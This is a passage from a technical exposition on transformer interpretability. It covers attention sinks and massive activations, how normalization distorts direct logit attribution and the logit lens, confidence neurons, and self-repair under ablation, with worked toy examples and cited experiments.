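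The first token's value vector is also short, so the head adds very little. In the earlier example, the sink received 97% of the attention. If its value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the head's weighted average has a length of at most about 0.13. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B contribute nearly the same vector at every position, so the little that the head adds is close to constant. This applies only to heads whose queries lie closer to the sink key than to ordinary keys, and the other heads still distribute their attention according to content.

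### The dispute over causation

This account suggests that massive activations cause sinks, and the order in which the two appear mostly fits. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers where each has its largest jump. Massive activations jumped two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

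The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear is weak evidence that one causes the other, because something else may precede both. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), the clearest sign that a sink will form is a change in the geometry of the residual stream two to three layers earlier. This change involves more than one extreme value, and disturbing it alters the sink.

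In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the second layer's MLP, then measured the average sink score in the third layer. Without this change, the coordinate averaged 8.8 and the score was 0.89. When they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the massive activation disappeared and the score fell to about 0.46, with little variation across ten sentences.

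This is good evidence that the sink in that model depends on what the MLP writes. However, setting the coordinate anywhere from −2.5 upwards left the score near 0.89, even though other tokens in the paper's example have values between about −0.8 and 1.0 there and are not sinks. Removing the outlier from the MLP's input was therefore not enough to break the sink; that took an abnormally negative value. It is also hard to tell how much of a sink is left at 0.46, because that score would mean perfectly even attention on a five-token text but a strong sink on a long one.

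A more general problem is that such an intervention changes both the direction and the size of the first token's vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) raises this objection to most experiments on trained models. Since attention layers in pre-norm models receive only the normalized vector, the change in direction could account for the whole effect.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio follows the measure of Gu and colleagues:

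| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Norms on both sides of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output norms, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

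DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its size, so it can't turn one outlier into a nearly constant vector. The model that used it had the second-smallest activations but the most sinks. The last row shows the opposite, with far fewer sinks but activations ten times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks usually occur together because pre-norm lets huge values accumulate and then converts them into a convenient fixed key. They think models use massive activations to build sinks but can do so without them. They also think sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones matter, which would explain why sinks became rarer when the loss left out early positions.

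The table supports the claim that sinks can exist without massive activations. The rows with 92 and 153 are stronger evidence than the row with norms on both sides, where the value of 520 is still well above the usual threshold of 100.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that both phenomena limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, because attention that goes to the sink doesn't go to them. Massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the outlier shrinks everything specific to the sink token about 16-fold before it reaches any attention head. The paper's main test suppressed the massive activations entirely and then removed the sink token's value vector, after which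 the sinks returned. Without a value vector, the sink token contributes nothing to the average, so other tokens can attend to it without taking in its information, and the massive activation is no longer needed.

Chen and Yao argue the reverse, that attention sinks come first and massive activations grow in response. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how the error would change with each internal value. When many later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients accumulate there. Passing a gradient back through RMSNorm divides it by roughly the normalization scale. A huge activation at the first token increases that scale, which weakens the accumulated gradient.

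To test this, they trained models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. A vector with squared length $9C$ keeps 90% of its length, while one with squared length $C/9$ keeps only 10%. The sink's value is already short, so the change mainly reduces the gradient that flows back through it. The sinks survived, and the first token's activations became clearly smaller without disappearing.

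These findings are largely compatible because they concern different stages. In a finished pre-norm model, attention heads have learned to rely on the vector that the massive activation produces, so disrupting it can weaken the sink. A model trained with another design can learn sinks without massive activations, so sinks do not require them. Sinks plausibly drive the growth of massive activations, but the direct test covers only small models.

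### How they develop during training

Attention sinks appear early in training. In a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw them emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. Their position depends on the training data. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token, where 14% of heads had one, compared with 2% at the first.

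The coordinates that carry massive activations also settle early in training. In Pythia-410m, the eventual top three were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. They stand out more as training continues. To measure this, McClendon and colleagues sort the coordinate magnitudes at the sink token and take the largest ratio between neighbours in the list. This ratio grew from near 1 to about 17 over training.

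Their own 51-million-parameter model never reached that stage. Removing its largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, so calculations that assume a single dominant value would mislead an analyst there. Gradients weakened in line with the root mean square of the whole token, as Chen and Yao's account predicts, and the largest coordinate had no special role.

Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits the growth. The peak size of the massive activation varied roughly with one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In the larger, 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the share of heads with sinks from 46% to 34%. Training on twice as many tokens roughly halved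 the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the share to 63%. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor measure of how strong a model's sinks are.

### Models with gates, sink terms or linear attention

If attention sinks exist because attention weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. At one billion parameters, this change lowered the sink score from 45% to about 2%, eliminated massive activations, and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sinks back.

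Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. When a head has nothing to add, this gate can shrink its output toward 0, so the head doesn't have to direct its attention to the first token. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues in which such a gate cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

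The gate has to depend on the current context to reduce attention sinks and massive activations. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate for each head computed from the current residual stream lowered the sink ratio to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186. A learned gate that did not depend on the input left them at 41.3% and 1,884. An analyst measuring a head's contribution in a gated model has to include the gate, since a high attention weight adds nothing when the gate is closed.

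A learned sink term gives surplus attention somewhere else to go. The model adds a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax's denominator:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$'s query. The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1. In a close relative of this design, Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key with a value fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, no head had a sink at the first token, and there were no massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 model with a learned key and value.

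The first token can still be an attention sink in a model that has a sink term. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that in DeepSeek-V4 the term doesn't absorb all the surplus and the first token still receives substantial attention, so both count as sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists many more designs that alter the softmax, the values or the normalization, some of which remove sinks or massive activations but not both. Measuring the two separately in each new model is therefore safer than inferring one from the other.

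Hybrid models such as Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 need a different search procedure. They use ordinary full attention in only a minority of their layers and linear attention, a family of designs that includes Gated DeltaNet, in the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these models peak just before each full attention layer. In hybrids with one full attention layer in twelve, this held for at least 99.4% of the cases they checked.

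The values fall further between peaks when the full-attention layers are spaced further apart. In 1.3-billion-parameter models with Gated DeltaNet layers, values between peaks averaged 18% of the height of the neighbouring peaks when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. An analyst who samples a single middle layer could easily pick one between peaks and wrongly conclude that the model has no massive activations.

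Ranking tokens by magnitude also becomes unreliable. The token with the largest value changes more often from layer to layer, so a layer-by-layer list of maxima can mix several tokens, and the sink token ranks lower. Su and colleagues therefore first average the attention each token receives from later tokens over all heads and full attention layers, and take the token with the highest average as the sink. They then follow that token's largest value through the network, whichever coordinate holds it. They found the same pattern of peaks in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 models, whose full attention layers already have output gates. In the hybrids they trained, adding such gates made the peaks much smaller but didn't remove them.

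## Splitting a logit among components

Direct logit attribution is the usual way to measure how much each component of the residual stream contributed to a prediction. It freezes the final normalization scale and splits a logit into one term per component. The terms add up exactly to the logit, but a component's term can differ a lot from how much the component changes the logit.

### Freezing the scale

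Let $r$ be the final residual stream at one position, $c_i$ the component outputs that sum to it, and $s(r)$ its normalization scale. Let $u$ be a token's unembedding direction with the final gain folded in. With RMSNorm, the token's logit is

$$L = \frac{u\cdot r}{s(r)} = \sum_i \frac{u\cdot c_i}{s(r)}$$

and each term of the sum is one component's attribution. Taking a term as the component's effect on the logit assumes that the model would have divided by the same number without the component. With LayerNorm, the analyst also subtracts the mean from each piece, and the normalization bias adds a constant that belongs to no component.

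Papers differ in how much of this formula they use. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) use the full formula, including the learned gain and each token's own standard deviation, to find out which parts of a two-layer transformer copy the first symbol of a string and which copy the last. They checked the attributions with ablation and patching. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores normalization, so its contributions are just the products $u\cdot c_i$.

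The name can also mislead, because van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use "direct logit attribution" for an intervention in which they patch out one component at a time and record how the logit changes. They criticize it because components ranked by it had to be restored almost completely before their model worked again. This result doesn't count against the method described here, which involves no intervention.

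### Removing a component and normalizing again

For one token's logit, the exact direct effect, which recomputes the scale without the component, is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot r}{s(r)} - \frac{u\cdot (r-c)}{s(r-c)}$$

Two small examples show how much this can differ from the attribution. Both use RMSNorm with gain 1 and a token whose unembedding direction is (1, 0), so the logit is the first coordinate of the normalized stream.

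| Final stream | Component | Logit with it | Logit without it | Attribution | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | (6, 0) | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 7) | (0, 6) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

In both rows the rest of the stream is (1, 1), so the scale is 1 without the component and 5 with it. The component (6, 0) writes 6 towards the token, and dividing by the scale of 5 gives an attribution of 1.2. But the component also raises the scale, which cuts the rest of the stream's contribution from 1 to 0.2, so the logit rises by only 0.4. The component (0, 6) writes nothing towards the token, so its attribution is zero, but it lowers the logit by 0.8 because it raises the scale.

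Rearranging the definition separates the two parts:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot c}{s(r)} + u\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s(r)}-\frac{1}{s(r-c)}\right)$$

The first term is the attribution. The second is the component's effect on what everything else contributes. It equals 1 × (1/5 − 1) = −0.8 in both examples.

Real components are usually small compared with the stream. In that case the formula is approximately

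$$\mathrm{DE}(c) \approx \frac{u\cdot c}{s(r)} - L\,\frac{r\cdot c}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is the component's share of the stream, measured along the stream's direction. The correction is that fraction multiplied by the whole logit, however small the component's attribution, so a small component can have a large relative error. Suppose a token's logit is 15, and a head supplies 1% of the stream and has an attribution of 0.3. The correction is 0.15, so the head's direct effect is only about half its attribution.

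Direct effects also have a drawback, because they don't add up to the logit. In the stream (7, 1), the direct effect is 0.4 for the piece (6, 0) and about −0.01 for the piece (1, 1), while the logit is 1.4. With many small components, the approximate effects sum to zero, because the shares sum to 1 and so the corrections sum to $L$. This makes sense, since shrinking every component by 1% would leave the normalized stream unchanged.

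### The measured error in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They ran 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and computed both quantities for the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute direct effect:

| Model | Error of attribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
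| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The intervals for the first two models overlap too much for the table to show that fine-tuning made attribution worse. The two formulas are identical if the model always divides by the same constant, so the zero follows from algebra and its row mainly confirms that the code works.

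The 49% is an average over heads and tokens, so it doesn't mean each attribution is off by about half. Baroni and colleagues averaged before dividing because they saw no consistent ratio between the error and the effect. We would expect this from the approximate formula, since the correction depends on the whole logit and on how the head's output is aligned with the stream.

The figure also depends on what "without the component" means. Subtracting the full output compares the model with one in which the head wrote nothing. Many heads write much the same vector on every input, so an analyst studying what a head did on *this* prompt might prefer to replace its output with its average. This shrinks both the change in scale and the effect being measured, so the relative error may not improve. If the component (6, 0) is (5, 0) on average, the difference (1, 0) has an attribution of 0.2, but the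 logit changes by only 0.005. This toy case is extreme because the stream points almost exactly along the token's direction, which is unlikely in a model with hundreds of coordinates.

Using a single logit also affects the error. Centring the unembedding changes $L$, and therefore the error, without changing the probabilities. Some of the 49% could thus come from a shift in the logits that has no effect on the model's predictions.

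Freezing the scale appears to work much better under other choices. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer to their average values and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. Baroni and colleagues used a different type of component, replacement value and measure of output, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which difference matters most. The 49% is best read as the error in single logits when whole heads are fully subtracted in one small model.

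### Comparing within and across positions

All attributions at a given position are divided by the same number, so the division doesn't change their ranking or their ratios.

That ranking may differ from the ranking by direct effect. For example, the earlier stream (7, 1) could be the sum of (4, 4) from component A and (3, −3) from component B. Their attributions to the first coordinate are 0.8 and 0.6, so A ranks higher. But removing either component lowers the normalized first coordinate from 1.4 to 1, so both have a direct effect of 0.4.

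When attributions are averaged across positions, even the ranking of components depends on whether each contribution is divided by the scale. Suppose head A writes 5 towards the correct token at a position with scale 5 and nothing at a position with scale 50, while head B writes nothing at the first position and 10 at the second. B has the higher average without the division, 5 to 2.5, but A has the higher average with it, 0.5 to 0.1.

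Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, leave out the final normalization when they look for retrieval heads, the heads that fetch an answer from a long text. They score each head by how much it writes towards the answer from the relevant passage, compared with an equally long stretch of other text, and average over all answer tokens and documents. They acknowledge that the normalization scale varies from one generated token to the next, but argue that it is roughly constant across heads at each step. This is right for the scale, but the gain multiplies each coordinate differently, so leaving it out can change the ranking of heads within a single step unless the analyst has already folded it into the unembedding. Their formula also uses raw head outputs, although two of the three model families they test, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1,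 normalize an attention layer's output before adding it to the stream.

The method still works well for finding a group of heads. When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, the model's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method only lowered it to 0.292. The scores of individual heads are less trustworthy. Activation patching on single heads gave a top ten that shared only two heads with the method's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. These tests don't isolate the effect of the missing scale, so other approximations in the method could explain the disagreement.

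### Confidence neurons

The component (0, 6) in the table above has a counterpart in real models. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons, because they change the model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks highest.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, with unembedding directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A stream of (1, 1) gives logits of 1 and −1, so the softmax assigns the first token a probability of 88%. If a neuron adds (0, 6), the stream becomes (1, 7) and RMSNorm shrinks the logits to 0.2 and −0.2. The first token's probability drops to 60%, even though the neuron's attribution is zero for both tokens.

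Stolfo and colleagues broke GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix down into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The strength falls almost to zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that hardly affect any logit directly. The six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively in those directions.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the resulting change in loss twice, once letting the final normalization scale respond and once holding it at its original value. The two measurements differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases the change with the scale held fixed was only a small fraction of the change when it could respond. They call the latter the "total effect". It is also a direct effect in the sense used here, because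 only the final normalization and the unembedding come after these neurons. They found broadly consistent results in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama families, the largest being Llama 2 7B.

One of these neurons, number 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly worsens correct predictions and reduces the penalty for confident wrong ones. When a passage of 100 random tokens appears twice in a row, the model predicts the second copy with high confidence. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first copy raised that confidence further, reducing the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%.

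An earlier head's direct attribution also leaves out its effect on neuron 2378, which lowers the model's confidence. Some heads in GPT-2 Small detect repeated text and promote the token that followed it the first time. Stolfo and colleagues made one of these, head 1 in layer 5, attend only to the first token in the sequence, which switches off its usual function. The neuron's activation fell substantially, so the head normally helps activate it.

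Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Medium normally and another without LayerNorm. The same three neurons stand out as confidence neurons in the original model and both copies. Fixing them at their average activations raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the copy without LayerNorm. Much of this result was predictable, because with a constant divisor, a neuron that writes to directions the unembedding doesn't read can't affect the output. The experiment also showed that fine-tuning hadn't given the neurons another way to affect it.

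Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons considerably, so a comparison with the original alone would exaggerate the effect of removing LayerNorm. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They also report that the neurons matter much less in the larger GPT-2 models, perhaps because the directions that the unembedding ignores are less clearly separated from the rest. The copy of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm makes more confident predictions than the original, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Disabling the confidence neurons would have this effect, but Baroni and colleagues suspect it has other causes too. The paper's later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, still reports that the neurons are inactive and narrows the title's claim to small models.

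Finding confidence neurons in newer models takes care. A simple search keeps neurons with large output weights and picks those that affect all logits about equally. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses this search and finds largely the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. Similar weights only partly support that conclusion, because the neurons could still activate more or less often. The filter for large weights can also miss entropy neurons, which have *smaller* output weights than other neurons in Llama 3 8B, according to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025). That paper instead selects neurons by how evenly they affect the logits and how much of their output falls in directions that the unembedding ignores.

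### Errors that normalization does not cause

Recomputing the scale fixes only one problem with attribution. Both the frozen-scale and exact versions hold the outputs of later components fixed, even when those outputs depend on the component under study.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later layers of GELU-4L, a four-layer language model built for interpretability research. The output of head 2 in the first layer stayed almost intact until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote its approximate opposite and together removed a median of 90.7% of it.

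This erasure depends on the later heads reading the earlier head's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output only from the input that the later heads use to compute their values, 91% of it was still present in the stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run.

Attribution treats what an early head writes and what later heads erase as separate contributions. Across 30 texts, the early head's attributions were strongly anti-correlated with those of the erasing heads (r = −0.70), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of its apparent effect on the gap between the top two tokens' logits. Subtracting the early head's output from the final residual stream doesn't reveal this cancellation, because the erasing heads' output stays in place. The analyst has to rerun the later layers to measure the total effect. Analysts need to take similar care with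 self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit the problem. One prompt says that something is in a cupboard, either on the top or on the bottom, but stops just before "bottom", which the model correctly predicts. Attribution credits the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, so the head can't have been using the prompt. Four other heads with high attributions lost much of their credit under the same test.

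The head writes nearly the same thing in this direction whatever the text, so subtracting its average output before computing the attribution would probably have exposed the problem. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. Their evidence that erasure can mislead attribution comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

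Later layers can also make a component's output useful. For example, a head may write a vector that is unrelated to the answer until an MLP layer transforms it. Gema and colleagues point out that no linear projection of the head's output can detect such a contribution.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an *earlier* layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which compares GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it, writes this as

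$$\hat p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the final normalization. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that for a pre-norm model this is the same as setting the output of every later block to zero.

The lens computes a fresh scale at each layer, so a change in a logit from one layer to the next reflects both what the layer wrote and how much it enlarged the stream. If the stream is (1, 1) and a layer adds (0, 6), the lens logit for a token with unembedding vector (1, 0) drops from 1 to 0.2, although the layer added nothing along that vector. An analyst could easily mistake this drop for suppression. The scale divides all the logits at a layer by the same number, so apart from the effect of the normalization bias, it distorts the probabilities but doesn't change the order in which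 the lens ranks the tokens.

At the first token, massive activations in one or two coordinates dominate the residual stream in the middle layers, so the logit lens mostly shows the unembedding weights for those coordinates, almost regardless of the text. The model normally cancels these activations before the final normalization, so the lens is a poor guide to what the model would predict.

Some failures have little to do with normalization. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map with an offset for each layer to bring the reading closer to the model's final output. When Gema and colleagues used such maps in their head scores for Gemma-3-27B, the scores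 picked out two heads in layer 11 that the plain projection had ranked low. They argue that the maps also correct for the normalization scale, but a fixed map can correct only for a typical scale, not for changes from token to token.

Models that normalize after each block need a modified lens. For a chess-playing transformer of this type, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* sets the later blocks' outputs to zero but keeps the normalization layers between them, with their biases removed.

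Researchers also apply the lens to small vectors, such as gradients, instead of the whole stream. Vectors close to zero tend to produce the same tokens as the zero vector. *Backward Lens* (2024) normalizes each vector first, which gave more readable results for gradients in GPT-2. Normalizing can help show what a vector encodes, but it discards the vector's size, so it can't show how much the vector matters.

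*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) turns lens readings into contributions that sum exactly to the total change in a token's probability. It integrates the gradient of that probability along a path through the chosen layers, including the normalization and the softmax. But each contribution equals the lens probability at one chosen layer minus that at the previous one, so subtracting ordinary lens readings gives the same numbers. In an example with Llama-3.2-1B, the probability of "capital" rises by 0.96 at layer 12, falls by 0.08 at layer 14 and rises by 0.08 at layer 15.

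Those numbers depend on the order in which the components are added. Adding (6, 0) to (1, 1) raises the lens logit by 0.4, while adding (1, 1) to (6, 0) lowers it by about 0.01. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores a layer's effects through later layers, and recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want the total causal effect. That advice is mistaken, because direct logit attribution also ignores those effects.

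### Choosing a correction

The most direct remedy is to compute the exact effect. This doesn't require running the model again, since the new scale follows from quantities the analyst already has. For RMSNorm with $d$ coordinates,

$$s(r-c)^2 = s(r)^2 - \frac{2\,r\cdot c - \lVert c\rVert^2}{d}$$

Recomputing the normalization scale takes only a few dot products per component, so there is little reason to freeze it when measuring one component's effect on one logit. However, effects measured this way don't sum to the logit, so an analyst shouldn't present them as shares of it.

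Attributing the *difference* between two tokens' logits often works well for explaining why the model preferred one to the other. The formulas stay the same, with $u_1 - u_2$ in place of $u$, so the error depends on how strongly the rest of the stream favours one of the two tokens. The head in the earlier example supplies 1% of the stream and has an attribution of 0.3 to a logit of 15. If its attribution to a rival token with a logit of 13 is 0.1, the corrections are 0.15 and 0.13, which nearly cancel. Attribution then gives a difference of 0.2, close to the direct effect of about 0.18.

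The remaining error grows with the gap between the two logits. This remedy also doesn't help with confidence neurons. In the two-token example, the neuron shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.4, but its attribution to the gap is zero.

For questions about confidence, it is better to report the scale effect separately, as Stolfo and colleagues do by comparing the loss with a frozen and a recomputed scale. A component's line in a table would then have two entries, one for what it writes towards the token and one for what it does to the divisor. The split depends on where the analyst freezes the scale. For the component (6, 0) in the stream (7, 1), all three of these add up to the direct effect of 0.4:

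| Scale used for the component's own writing | Writing | Scale effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Run without the component | 6.0 | −5.6 |
| Average of the two inverse scales | 3.6 | −3.2 |

*MambaLIFT* (2026) uses averages of this kind in an attribution method for a vision model, and the method gives LayerNorm's shared scale its own share of the credit. The paper warns that contributions can add up correctly without being causally valid, and the table illustrates why. Using the original run's scale makes the writing entry equal the standard attribution, so readers can compare it with published results and see how much the scale effect changes it.

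## Ablating, patching and steering components

To measure a component's total effect, researchers change its output during a run and let the change propagate through the rest of the model. The change alters every later normalization scale at that position, which rescales what the other components wrote. This part of the effect occurs even if no other component changes its output.

For example, removing the component (6, 0) from the stream (7, 1) lowers the scale from 5 to 1. A later neuron that reads only the second coordinate of the normalized stream receives 1 instead of 0.2, even though the component never wrote to that coordinate.

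### Self-repair through the scale

When researchers ablate an attention head, the correct token's logit often falls by less than the head contributed to it, a gap they call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for it in single heads on ordinary text, using seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They found that the final normalization contributes to self-repair, although they had expected later heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all of it.

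The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel there, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the head. Let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the token's unembedding direction with the gain folded in, and $\Delta$ the change that the ablation makes to the head's output. The scale is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it. The new logit is

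$$\frac{u\cdot(r+\Delta)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{u\cdot r}{S}+\frac{u\cdot\Delta}{S}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The ablation reduces that effect to zero and lowers the scale by about 2%, so $S/S'$ is 1.02. Then

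$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02\times 15 + 1.02\times(-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so 58% of the head's effect seems repaired, although no other component changed its output. The other components supplied 14.5 of the original 15, and the smaller divisor increased their contribution by 2%, or 0.29. If $S/S'$ were about 1.034, the logit wouldn't change, and at higher ratios, removing a helpful head would raise it.

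Rushing and Nanda compute direct effects at the original scale, so these effects equal the attributions in direct logit attribution. If the scale were recomputed, this head's direct effect would be 0.21, exactly the drop in the logit, and there would be no self-repair to measure. For a last-layer head, self-repair through the scale is therefore the same as the error of the frozen-scale approximation.

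As with direct logit attribution, the result also depends on which output the analyst measures. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits to average zero. If the analyst instead measures the difference between two tokens' logits, the first term multiplies only that difference. At a ratio of 1.02, a difference of 10 grows by 0.2 and a difference of 2 grows by 0.04.

### Why the scale usually falls

To measure the change in scale, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. They ran the model on a million tokens of its training text and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The ratios they plot range from about 0.96 to 1.06, so the 1.02 in the example is realistic.

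They suggest that a head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, especially on tokens where it strongly promotes the right answer and other components probably do too. Removing such a head reduces the norm of the residual stream.

The order of the three percentages also makes geometric sense. Write $c$ for the head's output and $q$ for the rest of the stream:

$$\lVert q+c\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + 2\,q\cdot c + \lVert c\rVert^2$$

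Zero ablation removes the last two terms, so the stream gets shorter unless $c$ points strongly against $q$. Replacing $c$ with a resampled output of similar length in an unrelated direction roughly restores the $\lVert c\rVert^2$ term, so the stream gets shorter only if $c$ pointed partly along $q$, which is a stricter condition.

Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three replacements changed the normalization scale by similar amounts. But for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Only the final normalization comes after this head, so the change in scale must be the cause.

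The formula also applies to activation patching, with $\Delta$ as the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs. Suppose the component that wrote (6, 0) to the stream (7, 1) wrote (0, 6) in the other run. Patching changes the stream to (1, 7), whose scale is also 5. The first coordinate of the normalized stream falls from 1.4 to 0.2, exactly as it would with a frozen scale. Patches between two prompts that differ in one detail probably often leave the scale nearly unchanged, because the component's output is likely to keep roughly the same length. Patching an early MLP layer that writes a massive activation in only one of the two runs would change the scale enormously.

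### What the 30% estimate measures

Rushing and Nanda are most often quoted as finding that normalization accounts for about 30% of self-repair. Their introduction and discussion describe the result that way, but they measured something else.

For each head and token, they subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization scale. They divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect, clipped the ratio to between 0 and 100%, and averaged it over the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. The average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

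A share of the direct effect can differ a lot from a share of self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. If the normalization scale contributes 0.15 of that self-repair, its contribution is 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

Capping the values can also make the average positive when the true average is zero. If the scale offsets 60% of the direct effect on one token and adds 60% to the loss on another, the true average is zero, but the capped average is 30%. Some positive figure would appear even if the scale changed at random. Rushing and Nanda capped the values because the uncapped ones, averaged over all tokens, were too extreme to interpret. They also point out that the scale's contribution could instead exceed the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. They advise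 treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, and it can support little more than that.

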